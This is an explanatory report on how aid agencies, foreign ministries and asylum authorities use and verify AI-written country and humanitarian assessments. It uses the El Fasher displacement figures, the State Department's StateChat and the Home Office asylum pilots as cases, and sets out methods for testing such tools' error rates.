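# Verifying AI-written country and humanitarian assessments in aid and diplomacy

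## How country and humanitarian assessments are made

Officials at aid agencies, foreign ministries and asylum authorities often make decisions about places they have not seen. They work from written accounts of, for example, how many people in Sudan need food, how dangerous a Syrian province is or how close a district is to famine. Specialists compile these accounts from documents that colleagues nearer the events compiled from interviews, local media and phone calls. In recent years, they have handed some of this compiling to language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chat assistants. Text in which a model combines or condenses several sources is called an AI synthesis. Verifying one means checking whether its sources exist, support what it attributes to them and were right in the first place, and whether anything important is missing. The same questions apply to documents that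 people write unaided, and many of the faults existed before AI.

### The main documents

A needs assessment estimates how many people in a crisis need help, what kind they need and how urgently. The *Sudan Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026*, published by OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian relief, estimates that 33.7 million people need assistance in 2026, 3.3 million more than the year before. Country teams follow a common method, the Joint Intersectoral Analysis Framework, which OCHA presents as the global standard. The main readers of these assessments are donors and the agencies that plan the response. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) lists the 33.7 million alongside the 20.4 million people agencies aim to reach and the $2.87 billion they request to do it.

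A situation report is a dated, attributed update on a crisis, giving needs, response, gaps and key figures. Host governments, donors, aid organisations and headquarters staff all receive it, according to OCHA's *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, a guidance page for its information staff. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, issues one on Sudan every month. In the November 2025 edition, its staff reported that UNICEF had reached 12.6 million people with safe water and that its appeal was still 51 per cent underfunded. Finn and Oreglia's *A Fundamentally Confused Document* draws on conversations with more than a hundred people who wrote or read such reports in 2008 and 2009. One donor said that OCHA's reports alone were never the basis for allocating money. Readers valued the reports more as an official record they could cite than as a basis for decisions. The format has changed since then, so these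 findings may not apply to current reports.

A cable is a formal written report from an embassy to its foreign ministry. It rarely settles a policy by itself, but it can determine what senior officials know when they make a decision. *Early warning of 'Apocalyptic Wasteland' in Gaza blocked by US envoys* (Banco, Landay and Pamuk, 2026) traces a cable from February 2024 that staff of USAID, the American aid agency, drafted for senior officials in Washington. USAID had had no staff inside Gaza since 2019, so the drafters relied on what a UN fact-finding mission had seen in the north. Two offices cleared the text, but the ambassador and his deputy then stopped its wider distribution because they believed it lacked balance. The embassy had let through an earlier cable on food shortages, and that information reached the president's daily briefing, where it caught the attention of several senior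 White House officials.

Country-of-origin information is evidence about conditions in a country, compiled for deciding asylum claims. The EU's asylum agency also includes countries of transit and return in its definition (EUAA, 2023). The agency's 2026 report on security in Syria, for example, covers all fourteen governorates. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, the report is for assessing individual applications and updating the agency's guidance on Syria (SNHR, 2026).

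Country assessment is the broader term, for any document that describes political, security, economic or human rights conditions in a country for people who must make a decision about it. The country policy and information notes of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for example, separate evidence from judgement. Its *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026) explains that one part of each note sets out country-of-origin information and a second part, the "Assessment", concludes whether a group is generally at risk. Caseworkers must apply that conclusion, though the facts of a case may justify a different result. A note can list many grave abuses and still conclude that there is no general risk, if the abuses are rare relative to the size of the group. A summary that kept the abuses but left out the reasoning about frequency would therefore mislead the reader.

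### From the field to a decision

In late October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a militia fighting Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher in North Darfur. The main count of people who fled comes from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, which runs a displacement tracking system.

IOM's *DTM Sudan Flash Alert* (2025), dated 5 November, estimated that 81,817 people had left El Fasher and nearby villages. Most were still inside El Fasher locality, the district around the town. A smaller share had reached Tawila and three other localities in the same state. The tracking team called the figures preliminary and said it was interviewing key informants (people placed to know about an area) remotely and could not verify the figures further. Even these initial figures were therefore second-hand, based on informants' rough estimates of how many people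 had arrived.

Under IOM's emergency manual, staff should check that figures add up and compare them with earlier reporting before a country office sends them upwards. These checks catch arithmetic errors but not an informant's bad guess.

On 10 November, OCHA reported the count in a press release carried by the news agency PANA. The release gave the start date, cited IOM as the source, and said that nearly 89,000 people had fled, with "many" seeking refuge in Tawila, Melit and Saraf Omra. It listed those three places first among the destinations, whereas IOM, five days earlier, had started its list with the district around El Fasher. Also on 10 November, *Sudan* (2025), a UN News article from UN headquarters, reported that the 89,000 had fled "from Tawila, Melit, Saraf Omra, and other localities". The article presented the destinations as places of origin, although its headline correctly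 named El Fasher.

UNICEF's November report contains a subtler error. It states that over 106,000 people had gone to surrounding localities, "primarily Tawila". IOM's *DTM Sudan Focused Flash Alert* (2025), with data to 8 December, counts 107,294 displaced people, 72 per cent of them still within El Fasher locality. About 8 per cent, some 8,600 people, were in Tawila, and only about 1 per cent were elsewhere in North Darfur. "Primarily Tawila" is therefore roughly right only for the small group that moved to another locality in the state. Somebody probably merged a statement about that group with one about the total.

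IOM could have missed a large influx because its interviews were remote. IRC's *Darfur* (2025) provides a separate check, since the International Rescue Committee had its own teams in Tawila, and by 29 October they had seen fewer than 5,000 people arrive. ACAPS's *Sudan Escalation of violence in Al Fasher* (2025), by an independent group of crisis analysts, reports about 6,000 in Tawila by 5 November, but it lists an IOM alert among its sources, so its figure may partly repeat IOM's.

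Figures can be condensed accurately. In two sentences, UNHCR's *Sudan Situation Darfur and Kordofan Flash Update #3* (2025) names IOM, gives the dates and notes that around 70,000 of the 106,000 had stayed within El Fasher locality. By contrast, *In Washington, Fletcher presses for action as Sudan war grinds on* (Mishra, 2026), a UN News story from February, ran under a photograph of a camp in Tawila. The caption still had the November figure of 89,000, worded so that a reader could easily take it for the number living there.

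Summaries get even shorter at headquarters. ECHO's *Sudan* (2026), an entry in a daily brief from the European Commission's humanitarian department, reduced OCHA's published plan for Sudan to a handful of bullet points, beginning with the figure of 33.7 million.

On 11 November the Commission announced another €1 million for people fleeing El Fasher (ECHO, *EU sends extra €1 million*, 2025). It singled out Tawila, which it said already hosted more displaced people than anywhere else in Sudan. The Sudan Tribune reported that the UN's relief chief allocated $20 million from an emergency fund to Tawila, Darfur and Kordofan. Nothing links either decision to the garbled versions, and the displaced people already in Tawila would have been a good reason to send money there anyway. There is also no sign that AI contributed to the errors.

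Finn and Oreglia's interviews help explain why reports lose detail as they move up an organisation. One field officer contacted more than 70 organisations a week and kept a spreadsheet to estimate how many people were fleeing a famine; all of that might become one bullet point in the final report. Managers who "cleared" reports read them for form and quality, but also had to consider governments. A donor recalled weeks of situation reports that listed 3,000 people affected while other figures showed 60,000, because OCHA had no reassessment that the host government had authorised. A reader who sees only the finished report cannot tell a deliberate omission like this from an oversight.

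### The traditional safeguards

Researchers of country-of-origin information have the most explicit rules, because their work may be challenged in court. They start with provenance, the record of who issued a piece of information, when and on what basis. Home Office researchers footnote everything, cite the primary source where they can, and ask who is behind each source, how they obtained the information and why they made it available. They do not rank any type of source above another, because a source that is unreliable on one subject may be reliable on another.

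Dates matter as much as names because readers need to know which period a report covers. The EU agency's Syria report covers events from 1 October 2025 to 31 May 2026. Its main research ended on 29 May, with limited additions until 19 June. A caseworker reading it in December therefore knows to look elsewhere for information about the autumn.

Comparing sources is difficult because documents that seem to confirm one another may rest on one source, a problem called circular reporting. The Home Office warns its researchers against two forms of it: "round-tripping", in which secondary sources cite each other, and "false corroboration", in which several sources cite the same original. For example, OCHA, UNHCR and ACAPS all drew on IOM for their El Fasher figures, and a reader who counted them as separate sources would be far too confident.

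Authors can also state how sure they are, as IOM did with the word "preliminary" and its note on remote interviews. But anyone who later condenses the text can drop the warning and keep the number.

The last stage is peer review. Specialists from other countries and organisations reviewed a Syria report that EUAA (2026) finalised on 8 June, and the agency's own staff then did a final quality check. In Britain, an independent advisory group regularly reviews a sample of the published notes. All this takes time, and the most thorough checking goes to the documents that are produced most slowly. The Home Office normally updates a note only about every two years. At the time of Finn and Oreglia's study, the people who wrote OCHA's situation reports were typically junior staff working in the middle of an emergency.

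Some of these institutions now apply the same standards to AI. The Home Office states that it may have used AI to prepare its notes and that a human editor always reviews the result. It refers staff to the *Paper on Ethical considerations for the use of Artificial Intelligence in COI* by ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross's country-of-origin research centre, which argues that AI must not undermine established research standards.

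### What a language model does

A language model writes by generating small pieces of text, each a word or part of a word and a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it is good at predicting the next piece across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Much of what it generates is true because it has learned a great deal from the true statements common in its training text. But generating a sentence does not in itself involve looking anything up, so a model can write "IOM estimates that 92,400 people fled" as fluently when no alert reported that figure as when one did. Smooth, specific prose is some evidence that a human author knows the material, but it is much weaker evidence when a model wrote it.

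Researchers recall in ACCORD's *Up and down (and up?) the AI hype cycle* that early chat assistants were also limited to their training data, which was two years old. Retrieval software addresses this by fetching documents from the web or a chosen collection and giving them to the model to answer from. The software can also attach citations so that a reader can trace a statement to a passage.

*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system of this kind, tested on 13 crises and 1,117 documents. The software splits each document into four-sentence paragraphs and groups those on similar subjects. A model writes questions about each group, the software retrieves relevant passages, and a model answers with citations. Further steps turn the answers into summaries. Citation precision and recall were both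 just above 76 per cent. As those measures are usually defined, this means that nearly a quarter of the citations did not support their statement, and nearly a quarter of the statements lacked full support. The system relied partly on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rate, but they do show that a citation may not support the statement it accompanies.

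Because the system retrieves four sentences at a time, it could easily fetch the total from the first line of IOM's November alert without the warning about remote interviews at the very end. The system also discards questions that are "too political", because the humanitarian experts the team consulted wanted non-political ones. That may suit an operational report, but it repeats the omission that Finn and Oreglia's interviewees complained about.

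AI can invent details even when it has the source document. Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala report in *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research* that ACCORD found made-up details in AI summaries of country-of-origin documents, and that its staff then corrected them.

The common word for such inventions, "hallucination", is too imprecise for a checker, who needs to know which errors opening the cited source will reveal. The El Fasher figures can illustrate five kinds of error if we imagine that an AI, rather than people, wrote the synthesis.

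| Error | Example | Does opening the cited source expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the AI produced a source, quotation, event or figure that does not exist | An IOM alert with a plausible date and total that IOM never issued | Yes: the source or the figure is not there |
| Unsupported claim: the cited source is real but does not say it | "106,000 people fled, mostly to Tawila", citing IOM | Yes, if the checker reads the passage |
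| Omission: something the reader needed is missing | The total of 107,294 without the 72 per cent who stayed in the district | Only if the checker reads beyond the cited line |
| Outdated information: true once, presented as current | 89,000 as the present total in February 2026 | Only if the checker notices the date and looks for a newer figure |
| Error already in the source | People fled "from Tawila", citing UN News | No: the citation is accurate |

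The last row poses a particular problem for retrieval. A model that answers faithfully from the UN News article will repeat the article's mistake with an accurate citation, and the checker has to go back to IOM's alert to find it. Retrieving more documents may not help. A search on El Fasher could return OCHA's release, the UN News article and UNICEF's report, which all feature Tawila prominently, and a synthesis could present them as three sources in agreement when the numbers in all three very probably came from IOM.

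## What aid agencies and foreign ministries use AI for

Most public accounts of AI in aid and diplomacy are too general to show how AI was used on any particular document. A few organisations have described their systems in enough detail for an outsider to see what material staff put in, what the model did with it, and who checked the result.

### Aid organisations

ACCORD uses AI to summarise documents for ecoi.net, the database of country-of-origin information it runs. This is the use closest to asylum decisions. Staff select a document, such as a human rights report, and a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned (further trained) for the task drafts a short summary in English and German. Before the entry goes into the database, staff check the draft for style, mistakes and invented details, and check the entry's labels, such as country, date and topic.

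ACCORD's staff caught the made-up details in its AI summaries through these checks. Edwards and colleagues, who wrote their study for ACCORD as master's students at the London School of Economics, do not report how many summaries were faulty or what the model had invented. Reviewers may also have missed some errors.

An invented detail in a summary may do limited harm, because a researcher who wants to cite the document will normally open it. An omission could do more harm, because a caseworker looking for evidence about a religious minority may skip a long report if its summary leaves out the two paragraphs on that minority.

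ACCORD also intends to use AI to pick out relevant articles from large volumes of news. This would be harder to supervise than summarizing, because a reviewer can compare a summary with its original but may never see an article that the software rejects. As of December 2025, ACCORD had no department-wide framework for using AI in its research, and it wanted the students' study to help it write one.

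UNFPA, the UN's sexual and reproductive health agency, has used AI on a much larger body of material, in its evaluation office's review of the agency's capacity for humanitarian work between 2019 and 2025. The team had more than 1,500 documents from 15 countries, many in French or Spanish, and over 600 interviews and group discussions. Such an evaluation judges past performance rather than current needs, but like a needs assessment, it requires condensing many sources.

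The evaluators tried two products and mostly used Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies. UNFPA (2026) describes three stages. First, the evaluators removed personal identifiers from the interview transcripts. The tool then summarised the transcripts and picked out recurring themes, alongside the team's manual coding. Next, the tool extracted relevant passages from the documents and arranged them by country, period and the assumption they related to. Finally, it helped compare countries and flagged where sources agreed or conflicted, so that the evaluators could look more closely.

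Evaluators reviewed all the AI outputs, compared findings with the sources and corrected or discarded anything inaccurate or biased. Evaluation managers and an outside reference group then discussed the findings in two workshops. An annex to the evaluation lists the AI tools the team used at each stage.

Reviewing every output is a demanding standard, but it covers only what the tool produced. If NotebookLM missed an important passage in one of the 1,500 documents, the omission could have gone unnoticed. Manual coding gave some protection against such omissions in the interviews. UNFPA does not describe people also reading all the documents, which would have defeated the purpose of using the tool.

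UNFPA reports a saving of $12,000, which it calls verified. That is $8 per document if spread over the documents alone. UNFPA does not show its calculation, so it is unclear whether the figure subtracts the cost of the hours evaluators spent checking. The team found the tools very efficient at extracting and summarising, but concluded that the resulting analysis "can be superficial" and that complex interpretation still depended on the evaluators. Its account of these limits is fairly credible, since the office has a strategy for expanding its use of AI and had little reason to play down the results.

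ReliefWeb, OCHA's website for humanitarian reports, uses AI to sort the thousands of documents that partner organisations submit each month. The software labels each one by country, type of disaster and area of relief work, and flags duplicates and near-duplicates before publication. It does not change the text, and human editors do the final review. In its own undated account, ReliefWeb said it was still developing two more tools, one to summarise long reports and one to flag sensitive or inappropriate information.

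Labelling software cannot produce a false casualty figure, but a wrong label can hide a report from anyone who filters by country. The limits of duplicate detection matter more to a checker. Software that looks for similar text would probably miss that the OCHA, UNICEF and UNHCR reports on El Fasher all use IOM's count, because their wording differs. Removing duplicates therefore does little against circular reporting.

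Some organisations also use AI to check information. Staff at CARE International UK, an aid charity, use it to review project reports and to cross-check project data and highlight inconsistencies. Edwards and colleagues note that people review these outputs too.

### StateChat

The US State Department's StateChat, an internal chatbot that staff may use with sensitive but unclassified information, is far bigger than any of these. It had more than 62,000 users in June 2026 and was used at 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*.

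The 98 per cent adoption figure refers to the State Department's global posts, not its staff. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page by the Technology Modernization Fund, which put $18.2 million of federal money into the project, reports "62,000 employees at 98% adoption across global posts". It gives the department's workforce as 80,000, so the share of staff would be about 78 per cent. In a careless summary, the fund's phrase could easily become "98 per cent of diplomats".

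The fund also reports that staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, or about 2.3 million over the year. No official could read more than a tiny fraction of them, so a tool that condenses them has obvious appeal. Neither number measures how many cables AI now helps to write or summarise, since one user might condense fifty cables a week while another only tidies up emails.

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of State published the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook*, which describes how it built StateChat and serves as a guide for other agencies that want similar tools. According to a version of the playbook that ChatGPT compiled for StratML, a website that collects government plans, the department spent about a year obtaining a security authorisation that allowed it to connect StateChat to cables, internal reports and files on its document-sharing system. StateChat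 can therefore use the department's own reporting as well as what an employee uploads. It returns an answer, a summary or a draft to the employee, who appears to be the main check on the output.

The playbook mostly describes testing before launch. About 150 people tried a first version, and the number of users grew to 8,000 over five months. Specialists tested for security, accuracy in context and misinformation, and independent testers covered ten categories of risk chosen for diplomatic work.

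The department has since switched the chatbot's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, after a presidential order to stop using Anthropic's products. In March 2026 the trade publication Nextgov/FCW obtained an internal document on the switch. Its article *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's data now runs only to May 2024. A source familiar with the earlier version said its training data ran to June 2025.

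The thirteen lost months included the fall of the Assad government in Syria. An employee who asked about Syria without supplying recent documents could have received a fluent description of a government that no longer existed. Nobody has reported such a case, and retrieval from current cables would reduce the risk. Still, test results for one model do not apply to its replacement, and a user may not notice that the model has changed.

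The department's main evidence that StateChat is useful is a survey of its users conducted between 26 August and 26 September 2025. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers for analysis. Among regular users, 90 per cent reported saving time, on average 1.6 hours a week per task. Ninety-six per cent would recommend the tool, though the report's wording leaves it unclear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of regular users.

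Employees chose whether to take part in the survey, and the department warned that "statistical inference is not appropriate", so the answers cannot support an estimate for all 62,000 users. The survey also took place before the change of model. The Technology Modernization Fund repeats the 96 per cent figure and puts the average saving at two hours a week, but leaves out the warning.

The fund's totals are also hard to reconcile. It reports that the main uses save 20,000 hours a week, or just over a million a year, yet it projects savings of nearly two million hours for 2026. Growth and minor uses might explain the difference, but the fund does not show its calculation.

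Some regular users reported no time savings. Their reasons included the quality of the answers and the time spent verifying them, though Smith does not report how many people gave each reason. This points to a weakness in time saved as a measure of success, because employees who paste in answers without reading them save the most time.

The State Department's generative AI playbook advises other agencies to measure the impact of their tools through surveys and focus groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). These methods can show whether people like a tool and which errors annoy them, but not errors that no user noticed. To find those, someone would have to compare a sample of finished summaries with the cables they summarize.

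The State Department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI. The training has made the tools familiar, but staff still need to understand when to question an answer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (October 2026). The department also plans to have several AI agents work together on complex tasks, which may soon make answers harder to question. Agents carry out a series of steps by themselves, so employees would have to check those steps as well as the answer.

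### What other foreign ministries disclose

Diplomats use AI for much more than cables. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists drafting speeches, analysing video of UN Security Council debates, sorting emails to consulates and detecting early signs of conflict. It is much harder to find out which ministries use AI for which tasks.

In reply to a written question in Parliament in September 2025, a junior British foreign minister said the ministry had used AI over the previous year for translation, document classification and data analysis to support its policy and consular teams (Malhotra, 2025, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). It was also taking part in a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The minister mentioned an acceptable use policy and "established assurance processes" but did not describe them. Translation probably matters most for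 country reporting, since a policy team may see a local source only in translation. The minister did not say whether anyone who reads the source language compares the translations with the originals.

The British defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* after a freedom of information request. If the ministry found a systematic fault in a model, it would have no central list of the policy documents to recheck. Practice at the foreign ministry may be different. Elsewhere in Britain, the Home Office and K4DD, a research programme on development and diplomacy, have piloted AI tools.

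Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, has committed to updating its published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* at least once a year. The December 2025 version groups DFAT's uses of AI into "analytics for insights", workplace productivity and image processing, and lists policy and legal work among the areas where staff use it. "Analytics for insights" might mean condensing political reporting from Jakarta or studying passport applications.

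DFAT is clearer about responsibility. Staff must complete training before they get access, each use has a named owner, and managers assess the risks beforehand and review them regularly. DFAT also promises to keep a "Human-in-the-Loop" at all times, but this could mean anything from an analyst who compares each sentence with its source to an officer who skims a page before sending it.

Someone used New Zealand's freedom of information law to ask the foreign ministry about every AI system in use, the results of any trials or evaluations, how often staff re-evaluate the systems, and how much they are used. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2026) replied that its systems keep search data for only 30 days, so its information covered 12 December 2025 to 12 January 2026. If that limit applies to what staff type into AI tools, the ministry could not use those records to reconstruct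 how a briefing from the previous winter was written. There may be good privacy and security reasons for deleting the data, but deletion also removes evidence that an investigator would want after an error.

The best-known Singaporean example is a tool that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built for himself. It organises speeches, transcripts and other material, much of it his own, into a searchable database, according to *Can AI broker peace?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted in The Star. Balakrishnan's rule is that "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability". He is likely to notice when the tool misstates his position, an advantage that an official using a similar tool on unfamiliar foreign sources would not have. The columnist suggests that the tool could also draft briefs and synthesise country reports, but does not report that it has done so.

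The British and Australian disclosures also mostly address accountability. They establish that policies exist and that people remain responsible, but they do not explain what a reviewer does with an AI-written summary of conditions in a country. They do not state, for instance, whether the reviewer opens the original documents, how long the review takes, how often it finds an error, or whether the finished briefing discloses that AI contributed to it. Ministries may answer some of these questions in internal rules, but without public answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is thorough or nominal.

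### Staff's own use of AI

Official statements mainly cover systems that an employer has approved or is testing. In the aid sector, individual staff have also used commercial tools, often before their employers had any rules about them. The best-known figures on this come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organisation, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that builds digital tools for aid work. The surveys are *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) and *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (January 2026).

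| | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Countries and territories | 144 | more than 120 |
| Have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| Use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75.0% |
| Use AI agents | not recorded | 29.8% |
| Report a formal AI policy at their organisation | 22% | 23.3% |
| Report that AI is widely integrated there | 8% | 9.0% |
| Believe AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54.0% |

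Respondents mostly used general products such as ChatGPT and Copilot for writing and editing, research, summarising and translation. These are the main tasks in producing a situation report or a needs assessment. In the second survey, 39 per cent of respondents at UN agencies reported a formal AI policy, compared with 31 per cent at international charities and 13 per cent at local organisations. Yet local organisations had the highest daily use, and they are often the first to write down what happened in a district.

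The 29.8 per cent figure for agents may include some people who had chatbots in mind. The 2026 briefing defines an agent as a system that takes actions on the user's behalf. An agent might, for example, choose which reports to open before it writes a summary. But the glossary of the 2025 report used "commercial AI agents" for ordinary tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

A larger problem is that respondents selected themselves. The two organisations promoted the 2025 survey through their own newsletters, social media and networks, which include the users of an online learning platform. They acknowledged that respondents were probably more digitally skilled and more positive about technology than the wider workforce. If half of all aid workers used AI every week, and those users were three times as likely as non-users to respond, the survey would show weekly use at 75 per cent. More responses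 would not fix this, because they would be skewed in the same way.

Self-selection also weakens the comparison over time. The organisers did not follow a fixed group, so the rise of five percentage points in regular use could reflect a change in habits or in who replied. The share who believe AI has led to better decisions rose from 38 to 54 per cent. That rise is harder to dismiss, but it is still a measure of opinion, and nobody compared the decisions themselves.

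The policy figures are also easy to misread because they are shares of respondents, not organisations. An agency with a hundred respondents is counted a hundred times, and some respondents may not know whether their employer has a policy. Edwards and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2025 survey as evidence that fewer than 25 per cent of organisations have formal AI policies. This changes what the figure measures, much as "from El Fasher" became "from Tawila" in the UN News article.

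Even so, the surveys show that large numbers of people use AI for this work. Three quarters of the 1,729 respondents, or about 1,300 people, use it for their work at least weekly, though the rate across the sector may differ. The 2025 report discloses that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for humanitarian work, which gives it an interest in the subject.

The 2025 report uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without formal approval or oversight. Some of these staff still take care to protect data, but they rely on their own judgement to do so. One interviewee, at an international charity in Lebanon, personally paid to build an AI agent for sensitive data because they considered it safer. In Yemen, another interviewee's team used AI to create a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate names from aid lists, without entering the names into the AI tool.

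Diplomats also improvise with AI. In *Leading from the Edge*, Kruchoski describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft recommendations, finishing several days of work in an afternoon. Kruchoski, a former State Department official who now consults on such technology, does not explain how the officer checked the result, and any checking also had to fit into that afternoon.

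Kruchoski argues for giving staff approved environments in which to build their own tools. He warns that when official tools fall short, people turn to commercial ones on personal devices and consumer accounts, which he sees as the real security risk.

Consumer accounts also make checking harder. When staff use an approved system, their employer can find out which model they used and test it, and may have a log of the request. If they use a personal account, a reviewer has to rely on the author to remember and disclose what they entered. An approved system can still give wrong answers, however. StateChat's security authorisation, for example, concerns the protection of information, not the accuracy of the output.

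Once someone pastes AI-written text into a cable or situation report, the document may not show which kind of tool produced it. Edwards and colleagues recommend that staff declare with each finished document which AI tools they used and for what purpose, and that they keep a record of their prompts. A reviewer could then see what the author asked the model to do. To check for omissions, the reviewer would also need the documents the author gave the model.

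## Testing a tool before relying on it

User surveys miss errors that nobody noticed, so to measure a tool's error rate, an organisation has to test it on tasks whose correct results it already knows and count the mistakes. Two British pilots of AI tools, one on asylum casework and one on research for the foreign ministry, gathered plenty of data but little from such tests.

### Choosing cases and defining errors

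The El Fasher reports would make a good test case. Testers could give the tool IOM's alerts, OCHA's press release, the UN News article and UNICEF's report, then ask how many people had fled by 8 December 2025 and where they were. IOM's December alert has the answer. The tool fails if its synthesis puts most of the displaced people in Tawila.

In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 20 articles by experts at ACLED, an organisation that records conflict events. The titles often gave away the conclusions, so the researchers wrote a neutral question for each article. They also blocked ACLED's website and any page published after the article, so that no system could copy the answer. But blocking pages does not remove what a model learned in training, so the safest test cases are events more recent than its training data.

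The answer key may be wrong. On another benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), Liu and colleagues examined 20 reference answers that their system had matched poorly, and traced 45 per cent of the mismatches to mistakes in the key. The reference documents should also be the same type as the tool's output. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares AI-written situation reports with professional documents from ReliefWeb. For one event, in Puebla, 10 of the 14 professional documents were infographics or snapshots, so the study does not use their score as a standard for full reports.

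Some test cases should contain a trap. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, planted realistic mistakes in source documents, such as inconsistent units and footnotes that contradict the text. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one plausible document with a wrong answer cut an AI research agent's accuracy by 48 percentage points, even though the truthful records were still available. The UN News article that described people fleeing "from Tawila" can be used as a trap as it is. Testers should score trap cases separately, because a test with many traps gives a higher error rate than staff would see in ordinary work.

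Testers need to agree on what counts as an error before they run the tool. They can start with the five kinds in the earlier table. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds the neglected contradiction, where an agent overlooks a conflict between sources and relies on the one it found first or the most prominent one. Citations also need more grades than pass and fail. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) distinguish support, partial support, contradiction, insufficient material and no citation. A page that the checker cannot open counts as insufficient material, so a dead link to a local newspaper is not treated as evidence that the claim is false.

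To catch omissions, testers have to list in advance what each synthesis must contain. For El Fasher, the list might include the total, its date, the share who stayed in the district and the warning about remote interviews. Testers who write the list after reading the output may overlook the same things the tool did.

Testers also have to decide whether to count wrong statements or wrong documents. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an automatic checker on reports by several research agents. Reports by OpenAI's agent averaged 46 statements, of which the checker confirmed 35, could not settle 8 and found nearly 3, or 6 per cent, wrong. Even a low error rate per statement can therefore mean several errors in one report. For someone who acts on a whole briefing, the more useful measure is the share of briefings with at least one error serious enough to change a decision.

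### Comparing with staff and timing the whole job

An error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often staff make the same mistakes unaided. The British government's AI unit asks whether a tool should match an expert or an average worker, and points out that no tool can beat a human benchmark defined as perfect. The passage appears in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned on the asylum tools. One solution is for reviewers to mark the staff's work and the tool's against the same answer key, without knowing which is which.

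In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) had two junior researchers review the same economic question in early 2024, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other 117.75, a saving of 23 per cent. Up to the first draft, the saving had been 36 per cent, but the government clients judged the AI-assisted draft weaker, and revising it took 27 hours, compared with 18.25 for the other. A test that measured only the time to the first draft would have overstated the saving by about half.

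Because there was only one researcher on each side, the difference could come from the people as much as from the tools. One review included 20 studies and the other 22, with only four in common, and both lists were credible. Testers should therefore expect some variation between competent staff and not treat one person's choice of sources as the correct one.

The time recorded in a test also has to include checking, even when the checker finds nothing wrong. If a summary does not show where in a long document each statement came from, finding the passage may take as long as reading the document.

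### The Home Office pilots

Asylum caseworkers read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and search the country notes described earlier. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted an AI tool for each task. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results.

| | Country policy search | Interview summaries |
|---|---|---|
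| Pilot period | October–December 2024 | May–June and September–October 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 50 | 60, then 45 |
| Staff without it | 30 | 15, then 15 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 270 | 334 |
| Cases logged without it | 214 | 95 |
| Average time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 39 | 26 |
| User confidence | 79% confident that it represented the country notes accurately, 5% not confident | 23% not fully confident in the summaries |
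| Specialist review before use | None reported | 9% of summaries removed |

The search tool finds and summarises passages from the country notes. Of the 37 minutes saved, about 12 came before the asylum interview and 25 while staff were writing the decision. The caseworkers logged their own cases. The Home Office chose offices that were available and does not mention assigning staff at random. Nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum were similar in the two groups, so easier cases probably do not explain the difference. The tool plausibly saves some time, but 37 minutes is a rough estimate.

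The confidence figure represents about 31 people. Users can know whether an answer is accurate only if they compare it with the country note, and a user who did that every time would save little time. Open Rights Group fairly objects that the pilot assessed confidence and did not measure accuracy, and the government has not since provided an accuracy figure. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister's answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated figures for the interview tool and gave none for the search tool.

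Technical specialists read every summary from the interview tool before caseworkers could use it, and removed 9 per cent for inaccuracies or missing information. This is the closest either pilot came to an error rate, but the Home Office does not separate the two faults, define them or state how many summaries the specialists read. If the 334 logged cases were the ones that remained, the specialists rejected about 33 out of 367. With a sample that size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6 to 12 per cent.

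Open Rights Group calls the 9 per cent rate "worryingly high", given that a wrong decision can send someone back to persecution. It is unclear whether that rate is worse than existing practice, because nobody measured how often caseworkers miss or misstate something when they work from the transcript alone.

The Home Office also concluded that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. For the interview tool, this is little evidence of how faulty summaries affect decisions, because the specialists had already removed the ones they recognised. This protected applicants during the pilot, but it meant nobody observed whether caseworkers would have caught the mistakes. If caseworkers now receive summaries without that screening, the finding does not apply.

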